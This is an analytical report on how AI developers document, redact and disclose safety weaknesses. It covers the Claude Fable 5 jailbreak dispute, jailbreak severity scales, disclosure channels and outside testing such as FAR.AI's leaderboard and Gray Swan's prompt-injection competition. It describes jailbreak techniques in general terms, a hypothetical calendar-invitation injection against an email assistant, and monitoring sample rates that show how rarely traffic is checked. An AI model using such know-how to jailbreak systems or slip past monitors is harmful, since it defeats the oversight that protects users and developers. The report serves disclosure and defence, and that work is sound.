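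A developer can share far more with a few vetted researchers than it can publish. In March 2026, Anthropic gave METR an unredacted report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) included a synopsis of the redactions made for the public version. The public benefits from such access only if the researchers' confidentiality agreements let them publish their conclusions.

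Rival developers don't fit neatly into the table, but they need working examples of attacks that also affect their own models. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, the Frontier Model Forum has brokered an agreement that lets members, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, share such information. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also want the public to know how much members use the agreement. Publishing the number of attacks shared each year would help attackers little.

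Regulators have the strongest claim to the full reports, but a government archive of every developer's unfixed weaknesses would be an attractive target for hackers. Copying reports between agencies increases the risk. Narayan (2026) suggests in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* that states use an existing platform for financial regulators as a secure channel. That seems safer than fifty separate arrangements, although one break-in could expose reports from several states.

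### What the law lets developers withhold

Signatories of the EU's Code of Practice may make cuts to the AI Office's copy of a Model Report only where national security laws require them. The Office must then follow the AI Act's confidentiality rules.

The public is entitled to much less. Under the Code by Samwald and colleagues, a signatory must publish a summary of its Model Report only if necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risks, and it can skip the summary if the model is at least as safe as one it has already assessed. Any summary must describe the results of the risk assessment and the mitigations at a high level. The Code doesn't require signatories to mark what they cut to protect mitigations or commercial secrets, so readers may be unable to tell whether a short summary comes from a brief Model Report or from a long one with most of the unfavorable findings removed.

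California's SB 53 is stricter on this point. A developer may redact the documents it has to publish only where necessary to protect trade secrets, its own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe the character of the redaction and justify it, as far as it can without revealing the redacted information. It must also keep the unredacted information for five years, so the original should still exist if a dispute reaches court. But these conditions apply only to what the developer wrote in the document, so they don't require a company to justify leaving out ordinary prompt injection.

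New York exempts incident reports from its public-records law, so journalists and customers can't request them. California has a similar exemption. Secrecy makes sense in the first days after an incident, when the report may describe an unfixed vulnerability, and it probably makes developers more candid with officials. Both reasons weaken with time, and the first no longer applies once the developer has fixed the vulnerability. From 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must publish anonymised, aggregated information about incidents every year. This may show how common incidents are, but it won't tell customers whether their own supplier had one.

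### Anthropic's redactions in August 2026

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's safety policy took effect on 8 July 2026, five weeks before the company's second risk report. In it, Anthropic gives four reasons for redacting a risk report, without ruling out others: legal obligations, intellectual property, public safety and personal privacy. Anthropic promises to disclose that each redaction exists and aims to justify it briefly, but warns that the justification will often be very general. Readers can learn little from some disclosed redactions. For example, one line in the table of contents of the February report, which came out under an earlier version of the policy, reads only "[Appendix redacted]".

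Anthropic's August 2026 report gave the share of internal traffic that its automated monitors examine, which was just 0.2% for one large category of requests involving tools. A dishonest employee could use that figure to estimate the chance of being monitored. If the monitor picks requests independently at that rate, it has an 18% chance of examining at least one of 100 requests and an 86% chance of examining at least one of 1,000, so a short operation would probably escape. But a security blogger used the same figure in a commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), to point out that all the cybersecurity incidents behind Anthropic's higher risk rating had happened in traffic sampled at 0.2%. If Anthropic had left the figure out, outsiders would have known about the incidents but not how little of that traffic was monitored.

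Anthropic withheld the monitoring system's specific weaknesses, including simple ways to disable it. It wanted to keep them out of search indexes and AI training data, from which a future model might learn how to avoid being monitored. It seems sensible to publish a figure that exposes a weakness but withhold instructions for exploiting it. The concern about training data is unusual because it may remain after the flaw is fixed, since a model could still learn from the description what kind of trick to look for.

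Anthropic listed ten security controls for protecting model weights and redacted its caveats on six of them without identifying which six. Readers learn that most of the controls have exceptions but can't judge how much the exceptions matter. This redaction is also easy to defend, because knowing which six controls have exceptions would help someone trying to steal the weights.

Another redaction is harder to accept. The Next Web reports that Anthropic removed one incident completely, although the instance of Claude that reviewed the draft considered it among the most informative about the model's alignment. The reviewer argued that Anthropic could have published an abstracted version, and that "the public record is poorer for its absence". Anthropic called the criticisms fair but left the incident out. Yet it described the lapse with its contractors' chats in great detail after closing the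 gap, including the setting that had switched off both the classifiers and their logs. There may be a good reason for treating the removed incident differently, but the public can't judge it.

One weakness of the policy is that a report on less capable models could omit crucial evidence without an outside review, unless the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee Anthropic, asked for one. Anthropic must obtain a full external review only if a report is "significantly redacted" and covers a model above a high threshold for automating AI research. A report is significantly redacted if someone who reads only the public version can't meaningfully judge whether they agree with its conclusions. Anthropic's chief executive, its responsible scaling officer, its board and the Trust decide whether a report meets that definition. However, many employees see the unredacted text and can object.

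The questions for external reviewers are better designed. Reviewers have to comment on the scope of the redactions, the reasons given, and whether any redacted passage matters to their disagreements with Anthropic. They also weigh Anthropic's interests against society's interest in transparency. In a risk update on Mythos Preview, Anthropic had mentioned this weighing only for commercial secrets. Text that might increase misuse needs it too, because nearly any honest account of a weakness helps an attacker a little.

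### Liability, reputation and trade secrets

Developers also have reasons for silence unrelated to attackers, such as the fear of being sued for negligence, meaning a failure to take reasonable care. A record that the developer knew about a jailbreak before someone used it would be valuable evidence for the victim. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote a warning from legal scholars that such records "might later help plaintiffs establish negligence", and suspect that some companies ignore reports for this reason. They note that OpenAI testified in April 2026 in favor of a bill to limit developers' liability for mass harm, though it later retreated from that position. This shows that developers worry about liability, but not that any of them has ignored a report because of it.

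Silence isn't a reliable defence either. A court may ask what a careful developer would have found out, and a lawsuit can expose internal messages. Samwald and colleagues try to reduce the fear of reporting by stating in the Code that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. That may reassure a company about its dealings with the AI Office, but a victim's lawyer can still use the facts.

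Developers also have reputations to protect. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that developers like to boast about how well their models withstand outside testers, so they have a reason to play down a universal jailbreak. Bad news can have much worse consequences than embarrassment. For example, the US government shut down access to Claude Fable 5 within days of its launch because of an alleged jailbreak that worked only on a narrow range of cybersecurity tasks.

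Trade secrets can be a legitimate reason to withhold details, but outsiders can't easily assess them. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that publishing it could speed up other AI developers. That is a commercial reason, although someone who worries about a race between AI companies might also call it a safety reason.

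Readers can often make a good guess at whether a developer withheld a detail for security or for some other reason. If a developer publishes a success rate of zero for one product and withholds the rate for another, security is a weak explanation, because the two figures are the same kind of information. Claude Cowork's missing result for probes alone looks suspicious for that reason, though Anthropic may not have run the test. Withholding details that attackers can't use is also suspicious. Simula's researchers noticed that Anthropic had stopped disclosing some details about contaminated training data, which usually means training data that includes test material. Those details matter to anyone judging the test results but are of little use to a jailbreaker.

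A security reason for redacting details should weaken once the developer has fixed the flaw, and it rarely justifies hiding the flaw from a regulator or a reviewer bound by confidentiality. A developer who cites security should be willing to say who has seen the full text and when it will reconsider the redaction.

The Office of Rep. Casar said Anthropic had not fully answered some of its questions, including which internal systems a compromised model could reach. Anthropic has a plausible security reason not to publish that, though it could tell Congress in private. The office also asked whether anyone inside or outside the company had warned it that such an incident might happen. Publishing that answer would not help attackers, though it might help someone suing the company.

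## How should documentation change when a new attack is found after release?

Someone will eventually test whether a calendar invitation can make the fictional email assistant forward private mail. If it can, the documentation's "not tested" entry is out of date, and the developer has to decide how serious the attack is, whom to warn, and what to switch off until there is a fix. In June 2026, Anthropic and the US government had to answer similar questions about Claude Fable 5 within hours, and they disagreed about nearly all of them.

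### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model, on 9 June. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) describes that model as exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic therefore limited Mythos 5, which has fewer mitigations, to a small group of trusted partners, and released Fable 5 to the public with cybersecurity classifiers.

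Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, soon found a way past the classifiers. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell the Treasury secretary, which he did the same day.

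The National Security Agency then helped review the finding and thought Fable 5's guardrails could be stripped away, according to *Anthropic Is Still at Odds With the White House* (2026), a WIRED story. On Friday 12 June, officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the models. An export-control order arrived at 5:21 pm. It barred all foreign nationals from both models, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so by 10 pm it had cut off everyone.

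Talks in Washington had stalled by the following Tuesday. On 26 June, the government let some US organisations have Mythos 5 back, and on 30 June it lifted the controls. Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a new classifier, which Anthropic says blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. Anthropic also says that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested both the old and new mitigations and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which had issued the order.

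### How serious was it?

On the evening of the order, Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called the jailbreak narrow. The company had seen a demonstration in which the technique found a few minor, known flaws, and said other public models could find them without a bypass. It complained that the government had given it only verbal evidence. Anthropic also noted that it had warned at launch that narrow jailbreaks would exist. It argued that withdrawing models over such jailbreaks would halt nearly all new releases if the government treated every developer the same way.

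David Sacks, a White House adviser, gave the administration's side the next day. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), he said that a trusted partner had bypassed the guardrails separating Fable 5 from Mythos 5's cyber abilities, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. He thought a bypass that lets people operate a cyberweapon had to be serious. A senior official went further in FOX Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026), saying that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that gave access to the more advanced model's full cyber abilities.

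Katie Moussouris, a specialist in vulnerability disclosure, read the research paper that Anthropic believed was behind the order. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she writes that the researchers used code with publicly known flaws and new code with flaws they had planted. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but helped when the request looked like ordinary maintenance. Turning its answers into test scripts took several manual steps. Moussouris considered this normal defensive work, not a bypass. Her description supports Anthropic's, but Anthropic chose to show her the paper, and she may not have seen whatever the other five companies found.

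Agreed documentation could have settled some of these disagreements:

| Question | Anthropic's side | Government's side | Could a shared record have settled it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| What did the jailbreak unlock? | Minor flaws that other models can find | The full cyber abilities of Mythos 5 | Largely, with the same tasks run on Fable 5, Mythos 5 and other models |
| Did Anthropic refuse to fix it? | No; the first call included no details | Yes; Amodei declined to fix or withdraw it | Partly, with the times of each request and the evidence sent |
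| Was Chinese access to Mythos a reason for the order? | Officials never raised it in talks about the jailbreak | Partly, according to a person familiar with the matter | No |
| Should a narrow jailbreak take a model offline? | No | Yes, until Anthropic fixes it | No, but both sides could have agreed on a threshold beforehand |

The account of Chinese access comes from *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026). If that account is right, even a perfect record of the jailbreak might not have prevented the order.

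The first row in the table mattered most, and Anthropic later ran much of the necessary test. It found that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, a Chinese open-weight model, could identify the same flaws as Fable 5. Amazon's report also included one piece of code that showed how to exploit a flaw. All eight models Anthropic tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration.

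These results are strong evidence about the outputs in Amazon's report but weaker evidence about the technique, because someone with more time might have used it to unlock a capability that only Mythos 5 has. The officials seem to have worried about what the technique could unlock, but Anthropic mostly answered questions about the outputs already reported. Testers would have had to try variations of the technique on harder tasks and publish how far they got to settle the question.

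The government disclosed even less. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* (2026) noted that the government had published neither the order nor its reasons. Public guidance could have described the threat, what Anthropic had to do about it, and whether other companies' models had the same weakness, which those companies would have wanted to know.

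### What the fix cost

Moussouris had predicted that nobody could remove this behaviour without making the model worse at defensive work. She was right at least that the fix would have drawbacks. Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that some users were complaining within days about restricted coding tasks and blocked questions on basic biology.

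The fix probably did little to hinder an attacker who wanted only what was in Amazon's report, because blocked requests still go to Opus 4.8, one of the models that could find the same flaws. It may have done more to stop variations that would have used Fable 5's stronger abilities, but Anthropic published no figures for those.

### Anthropic's severity scale

Anthropic responded to the dispute by drafting a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners in Glasswing, its programme for giving cyber defenders access to Mythos. The levels run from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below.

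An assessor scores the jailbreak on four axes:

- **Capability gain**: how far it takes attackers beyond the tools they already have. The top score is for output at the level of an expert, or output that greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences if someone misuses it.
- **Breadth**: how many targets, tasks or types of attack the same technique works on. A technique that works on a single vulnerability scores 0.
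- **Ease of weaponization**: how little effort and skill with language models it takes to turn the known technique into a working attack.
- **Discoverability**: how easily an attacker can get hold of the technique. A public technique gets the full score, and one that a trusted finder keeps confidential gets 0.

The assessor adds the four scores, and the total determines the initial level unless capability gain is 0. In that case, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0, however broad, easy or well known it is.

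Adding scores can give a lower total to the technique that most people would worry about more. For example, if each axis runs from 0 to 4, a secret technique that helps experts break into one type of system might score 4, 1, 1 and 0, for a total of 6. A well-known trick that saves beginners a little time on many tasks might score 1, 4, 4 and 4, for a total of 13.

Assessors can raise the level above the initial one, which comes from adding up the scores. Anthropic gives three examples of good reasons to do so: an output that is dangerous by itself, such as a new critical flaw in widely used software; a jailbreak that nobody can fix soon; and a jailbreak that becomes much worse when combined with another open finding. Assessors can't lower the level below the initial one. A developer grading a jailbreak of its own model would usually prefer a low rating, and this rule stops it from arguing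 the result down.

The rule depends on accurate scores, though. A developer that scores capability gain at 0 when it should be 2 gets a CJS-0 without breaking any rule. On Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's technique would probably have scored 0 on capability gain, but officials who believed it unlocked Mythos 5 would have scored it high. With the scale, both sides would still have disagreed, but they would have known that they disagreed about one score and which experiment would help settle it.

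### Log4Shell and the moving baseline

Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a flaw in logging software that many Java applications use. The flaw became public in December 2021, and Beraud (2024) notes that it scored 10 out of 10 on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), the usual severity scale for software flaws.

If a jailbreak had gotten a model to find Log4Shell in December 2021, when no other tool could, the capability gain would have been large and the rating high. If the same jailbreak gets a present-day model to find the same flaw, the capability gain is 0 and the rating is CJS-0, even though the model has done the same thing, because every scanner now detects the flaw.

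A CJS rating therefore needs a date and a list of the tools the assessor used for comparison. Without these, a reader who sees a rating fall from CJS-3 to CJS-0 might think the developer had fixed the jailbreak. Ratings can also rise, because a secret technique scores 0 for discoverability but gets the full score once someone posts it online. The rule against lowering a rating applies within one assessment, so a later assessment can still give a lower rating.

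Measuring a jailbreak against other tools makes sense, because blocking something that any open-weight model will do protects few people. But it also makes the least protected capable model the baseline for everyone. If five developers release models that will write the same dangerous program after a simple jailbreak, each can cite the other four and rate its own jailbreak CJS-0. The scale has no level for the total danger, which may be considerable.

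### The CNAS proposal and ordinary software scores

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, proposed its own four axes while Fable 5 was still offline. CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) is advice for the government, whereas Anthropic's scale is mainly a tool for developers to use with governments and each other. Most of the axes overlap:

| CNAS axis | What it measures | Nearest CJS axis |
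|---|---|---|
| Universality | Whether the jailbreak works on one prompt, across one subject or across several | Breadth, but only within cybersecurity |
| Depth | Whether it works in a single exchange, a conversation or a long task by an agent | None |
| Unlocks | How dangerous the resulting help is, and whether it is available elsewhere | Capability gain |
| Diffusion | How many people can get or reproduce it | Discoverability and ease of weaponization |

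It is also useful to record an attack's depth, meaning whether it works only in single exchanges or also through long agent tasks. CNAS notes that, according to the Fable 5 card, testers from the UK's AI Security Institute developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to long agent tasks within days. An attacker who controls an agent can leave it running instead of doing most of the work between single answers. The CJS scale may capture some of this difference under ease of weaponization, but a reader couldn't tell an attack's depth from the total score.

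CNAS keeps its axes separate instead of combining them into a score. It wants CAISI and the NSA to reproduce each reported jailbreak, try variations, test other companies' models and match the response to the risk. Responses could range from a patch or identity checks for users to a complete shutdown. This process would have been a better way to handle Amazon's report than a 90-minute deadline, although a government could still ignore the result of its own assessment.

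CVSS, which scores ordinary software flaws from 0 to 10, shows why relying on the number calls for caution. *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023) puts high severity at 7.0 to 8.9 and critical at 9.0 or more. The CVSS base score describes the flaw itself, so unlike a CJS rating, it doesn't fall when better scanners appear. Separate threat metrics deal with changes over time.

Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026) argues that companies have often misused CVSS by fixing flaws strictly in order of score. It cites research in which this reduced risk no more than fixing flaws at random, because the score doesn't account for whether anyone is exploiting the flaw or how important the affected system is. The US cybersecurity agency CISA has since stopped using CVSS scores to set repair deadlines for federal agencies.

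The CJS scale has a similar gap. A jailbroken customer-service chatbot and a jailbroken agent with access to a company's servers could get the same rating, although the second can do far more damage. The scale also doesn't suit the email assistant, because a planted calendar invitation that steals mail gives the attacker no new hacking ability to score and harms the mailbox's owner. OWASP is developing a broader system, AIVSS, which also covers AI agents and data poisoning. Resilient Cyber argues that AIVSS or another independent body's system should become the standard, because companies shouldn't own the scale that measures their failures. The writer is a founding member of AIVSS, but the argument is still sound.

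The industry's proposal now extends beyond Anthropic. In November, the Frontier Model Forum proposed a CVSS-style system that grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, according to *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026). The Forum has a wider membership than Glasswing's drafting group, but its members are still the companies whose models would be rated.

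### Where to report a jailbreak

A severity rating is useless if the report never reaches anyone who can assess it. Amazon's researchers could contact Anthropic directly. Most people can't, and what they can do instead depends on the company and the subject. Barton-Cooper and Gleave described these routes in August 2026:

| Developer and subject | Route | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, cybersecurity | Public programme for Fable 5 on HackerOne, a platform for reporting flaws | Unpaid; no confidentiality agreement; the finder agrees the timing of publication with Anthropic and may tell other affected developers |
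| Anthropic, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Bug bounty, which pays for successful reports | Anthropic must accept the applicant; the finder may not disclose even fixed jailbreaks without its consent |
| OpenAI, the same weapons | Bug bounty | OpenAI must accept the applicant; confidentiality covers all prompts, answers, findings and messages |
| Google DeepMind | Feedback button or legal complaint form in the product | Neither asks for the method or promises any action |
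| SpaceXAI | Email address | Jailbreaks fall outside its bounty programme |
| Meta | No dedicated route | Its disclosure programme excludes jailbreaks |

In October 2025, Barton-Cooper reported a universal jailbreak that had produced detailed instructions for a chemical weapon to the SpaceXAI address, and got only an automated reply. Researchers may also face legal risk, because testing for harmful answers breaks most developers' usage rules and the usual legal protection for security researchers may not cover jailbreaks.

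Google doesn't run a disclosure programme for jailbreaks because it believes they take long-term work to fix. That might justify not promising a quick fix, but it isn't a good reason to refuse detailed reports. If a flaw takes a year to fix, attackers have a year to use it, so the developer needs to know about it early. Google may also fear getting too many trivial reports, but a published severity scale would help it sort them.

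The confidentiality agreements at Anthropic and OpenAI are much broader than they need to be to stop finders from publishing too early. They have no end date, and they may stop a finder from warning another company whose model has the same weakness. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would keep full prompts and harmful answers confidential but let finders describe their work in general terms after a fix or an agreed delay. They also want finders to have explicit permission to tell governments and other affected developers.

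Even an open programme needs someone to answer reports. On 5 December 2026, iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026) reported a researcher's complaint that Anthropic wasn't answering. He said that ways around the protections on its chatbots still worked, although he and collaborators from the Software Engineering Institute's CERT team had described them in July. This is one person's account, and Anthropic may consider the findings minor. A public entry with a status and severity rating would let outsiders see whether a finding was minor or had been neglected.

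### A clearinghouse for reports

Someone who finds a jailbreak that works on five companies' models may have to report it under five sets of rules. Anthropic said in *Reporting structure for vulnerabilities*, an undated page, that developers needed a process for disclosing risks and mitigations to each other, and that it was piloting one with other labs.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearinghouse. It would accept reports all year, check who is submitting them, grade them on one scale and notify every affected developer and relevant government agency at the same time. After an agreed delay, the finder could publish and would get a reward funded by the developers. The clearinghouse would also publish how many jailbreaks each model had, how severe they were and how long the fixes took. Until it exists, Barton-Cooper and Gleave would let finders appeal a developer's grading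 to an outside expert.

CNAS would give much of this work to CAISI and the NSA instead. A government body can work with classified information and already has contact with the companies. But after June, a company might hesitate to report a jailbreak of its own model to the people who could shut that model down. An independent body would be less threatening, but it would have no power over a developer that ignored it. The White House has also started a clearinghouse, but for software vulnerabilities, not jailbreaks. Moussouris describes it as coordinating scans and prioritising repairs in open-source software and critical infrastructure.

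The nearest thing to an independent clearinghouse is FLARE-AI, an open-source reporting tool that researchers from MIT, Stanford, Princeton and three other universities released in July 2026. It sends reports about AI flaws into CERT/CC's existing process, so someone who finds a flaw can fill in one form and work through an experienced intermediary. Barton-Cooper and Gleave caution that it is at an early stage and that developers can choose not to take part.

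### From a report to a published entry

Suppose a researcher tells the email assistant's developer on 4 June that a calendar invitation can make the assistant forward private mail. The developer acknowledges the report the same day and reproduces the attack, which succeeds in 30 of 200 attempts. It then tests other kinds of invitation and every supported version, because the researcher probably tested only one, and finds that version 2.1 is vulnerable as well as 2.2.

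The developer can protect people before it finishes this work. On 5 June, it switches off calendar access by default and warns customers that invitations are unsafe, without explaining how the attack works. Anthropic has made a similar promise for the most severe jailbreaks: staff will watch the main reporting channels around the clock, and it will apply preliminary mitigations as soon as it has confirmed the severity. If confirmation takes long, or if the parties disagree as they did in June, a temporary measure that takes little effort is better than waiting.

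On 18 June, the developer updates its classifier and repeats the test. None of the original 200 attempts succeeds. But when testers who know about the update write new invitations, 8 of 200 succeed. The developer should publish both results, along with the share of ordinary invitations that the new classifier blocks.

The developer can then publish the entry and credit the researcher. It should keep the earlier text visible and mark "not tested" as replaced on that date, so a company that relied on the old version can see what changed. Some laws specify what requires an update and how soon it is due, but a company whose assistant reads calendars needs the warning long before a full report is ready.

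### What an update should record

The table applies the fields of an update to the jailbreak of Fable 5, using what Anthropic had published by the time the model returned:

| Field | What to record | Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | When the report arrived, and when the developer confirmed, fixed and published it | Amazon's finding by 11 June; full account on 30 June. Anthropic gave no date for receiving the report |
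| Affected versions | Every version tested, including those that resisted | Fable 5 |
| Severity | The rating, who assigned it, the edition of the scale and the tools used for comparison | Minor according to Anthropic, serious according to the government; eight other models compared |
| Interim measure | What the developer switched off or restricted, and for how long | Fable 5 offline for everyone from 12 June to 1 July |
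| Fix | What changed, and its side effects | New classifier; more harmless coding requests blocked; Opus 4.8 answers blocked requests |
| Retest | Results before and after, the number of attempts, the tester, and whether the attacks were new | Technique blocked in over 99% of cases; CAISI also tested the mitigations. No number of attempts and no false-positive rate |
| Whether the fix has held | The latest retest, including on newer versions | Too early to say on 1 July |

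An attacker can keep trying even if the new classifier misses the technique less than 1% of the time. Anthropic says the few answers that get through aren't detailed enough to help an attacker, which would make repeated attempts less worrying. Readers could better judge this claim if they knew how many of those answers Anthropic had examined.

Developers are most likely to neglect the last field because nobody is asking about the attack any more. They should repeat the test with each new model and after any change to the classifier. The entry might then read "no successes in 200 attempts, 20 September, version 2.3". Resilient Cyber reports that NIST's Apostol Vassilev has proved that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt, which is another reason not to write "fixed".

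A new attack method can also make an entry out of date before anyone tries the method on that product. CNAS reports that one of Anthropic's defences had withstood more than 1,700 hours of red teaming by January 2026 without a universal jailbreak. In February, the UK's AI Security Institute developed a stronger automated method for attacking closed models, and in April it found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 within six hours. A developer whose last test was in January should have added a note in February that its results predated the new method, and then run the test again.

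## How can outsiders check what the documentation says?

If the email assistant's developer publishes "no successes in 200 attempts, 20 September, version 2.3", customers have only its word for it. An outsider could repeat the 200 attempts, write new calendar invitations and try those, or ask to see the developer's logs and reasoning. Each check needs different access and can miss different things:

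| Check | Access needed | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating the developer's test | The original attacks, and the same version and settings | Attacks the developer never thought of; a badly designed test |
| Running a new test | Often just an ordinary account; more to test the model without its mitigations | The cause of a failure; internal monitoring; anything customers can't reach |
| Examining the evidence and reasoning | Internal documents, logs and staff | Evidence that nobody collected, or that the developer hides |

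A repeated test rarely gives the same number. If attacks on the assistant succeed 0.5% of the time, there is a 37% chance of seeing no successes in 200 independent attempts. An outsider who gets two successes therefore hasn't shown that the developer lied. The bigger obstacle is getting the attacks, because developers and testing companies keep most of them private.

### The DEF CON exercise

Outsiders also need claims specific enough to be proved wrong. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes how the Allen Institute for AI let hackers test its open model OLMo, with WildGuard as the filter, at the DEF CON hacking conference in August 2024. The organisers deliberately put lofty claims in the model card and told the hackers they would fail to find flaws. Over two days, 495 participants filed 200 reports and won $7,400 of the $10,000 in prizes. A successful report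 had to show that a problem was important, support it with evidence, and explain how it contradicted the documentation.

Most rejected reports showed a single example of a known kind of failure. One prompt that gets past a filter doesn't contradict a card unless the card says the filter stops every prompt. At first, the judges paid $50 for an interesting single prompt and $500 for a systematic failure, but participants could mass-produce jailbreaks and collect $50 for each. After the first day, the judges accepted jailbreaks only if they showed a more general failure. One security engineer initially found this frustrating, but learned to build a proper case and earned $2,350.

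Another participant noticed that the model card's broad claims seemed to cover legal advice. OLMo gave legal advice readily, and some of it was wrong or invented. The judges changed the card to rule out that use, which helps anyone who reads the card but doesn't change the model. A developer could respond to every report this way, until almost no claims were left in the card.

While processing the reports, the judges found that the filter was more permissive than they had expected. When WildGuard flagged a request, the system prompted OLMo again with added instructions to refuse, instead of inserting a fixed refusal. Participants had been exploiting the effects of this set-up without being able to see it. They could show that the product failed, but finding out why required inside access.

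The system logged every prompt and answer, so participants couldn't report only the failures. Spot checks found several reports whose arguments didn't match their data. Developers and outside testers could reasonably ask each other for the same kind of log.

### FAR.AI's leaderboard

FAR.AI needed only the developers' ordinary APIs for the jailbreak tests it ran in June and July 2026. The tests, described in *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), drew on 67 techniques collected mostly from research papers, code repositories and online forums. Of these, 23 carry the harmful request, for example inside a story. The others add to the request, disguise it or follow up on the model's answer. Of the more than 100 million possible combinations, FAR.AI tried 1,000 picked at random and another 500 chosen by one experienced red-teamer.

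The testers wrote 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Trying every jailbreak with every request on four models would have taken more than two million runs, so they tested in stages. A jailbreak first had to work on at least half of eight requests in an area, then on at least half of 24 others. The testers tried the jailbreaks that passed both stages on all 72 requests in the area, and FAR.AI called a jailbreak universal if it succeeded on at least 75% of them.

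| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 chosen by the expert | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |

Against Grok, 77% of the expert's combinations worked, compared with 6.3% of the random ones. The expert used the same techniques as the random search, so most of the advantage came from knowing which to combine.

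### What $58 buys

FAR.AI spent roughly $3,700 on the random search against Grok and found 63 jailbreaks, or $58 per jailbreak. That figure is a poor estimate of what a real attacker would pay, because an attacker would also need FAR.AI's toolkit, which took skilled people time to build, and might lose accounts.

Timm and colleagues also calculated the cost for an attacker who needs only one jailbreak. This attacker tries one combination at a time on eight requests, tests the promising ones on about 100, and stops at the first that proves reliable. The calculation treats near-identical jailbreaks as partly the same discovery. Depending on the area, the estimated cost is $102 to $206 for Grok and $307 to $581 for Gemini. These figures leave out biology, where the random search found no universal jailbreak against either model.

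Individual figures depend heavily on the method. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), puts the cost of breaking Grok in the cyber area at $24 and calls cyber the model's weakest area. The second calculation puts that cost at $206, the highest of the four areas where Grok broke. The ranking of the models is much more reliable, since it stayed the same under every setting that Timm and colleagues tried.

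The $14,000 figure for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol is a statistical lower bound. All 1,000 randomly chosen combinations failed, so by the rule of three, fewer than about 0.3% of such combinations work. But 0.3% of the 100 million possible combinations is 300,000, so many working jailbreaks could remain even among the techniques that FAR.AI tested.

### Why passing doesn't prove security

FAR.AI left out adaptive attacks, which cost more to run but can be especially effective against well-defended models. Its test found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, although the UK's AI Security Institute had found one in April. OpenAI may have blocked that attack in the meantime, but a customer who relied on the leaderboard alone would not have known it had existed.

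The automatic grader missed 23.6% of the successful answers in a human-labelled sample and wrongly counted 2.3% of the failures as successes. If those rates held throughout, a jailbreak that worked on 90% of requests would score only about 69% and miss the 75% threshold. In biology, the grader missed a third of the successes, so even a perfect jailbreak might score about 67%. These misses could partly explain why the random search found no universal jailbreak in biology, but they can't be the whole explanation, because ten of the expert's combinations passed there against the older Grok 4.3.

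Outsiders' summaries need checking too. FAR.AI's announcement says the $58 attack on Grok 4.5 got harmful information "across every domain we tested", but the technical report lists no universal jailbreak in biology for that model.

FAR.AI has turned its test into a Minimal Standard for Safeguards. A model fails if a combination of these common techniques can reliably get usable help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks. Failing is strong evidence of weak protection, because other developers already use defences that stop these attacks. FAR.AI itself says that a pass shows much less. The standard also sets no limit on false positives, so a model could pass by refusing harmless questions too.

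### Gray Swan's competition

People are a harder test than a fixed set of combinations because they can learn from each failure. Gray Swan ran a three-week competition, with $40,000 in prizes, in which 464 people attacked agents built on 13 models. The 41 scenarios included email assistants, coding agents and agents that operate a computer. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) reports about 272,000 attempts at indirect prompt injection, of which 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded.

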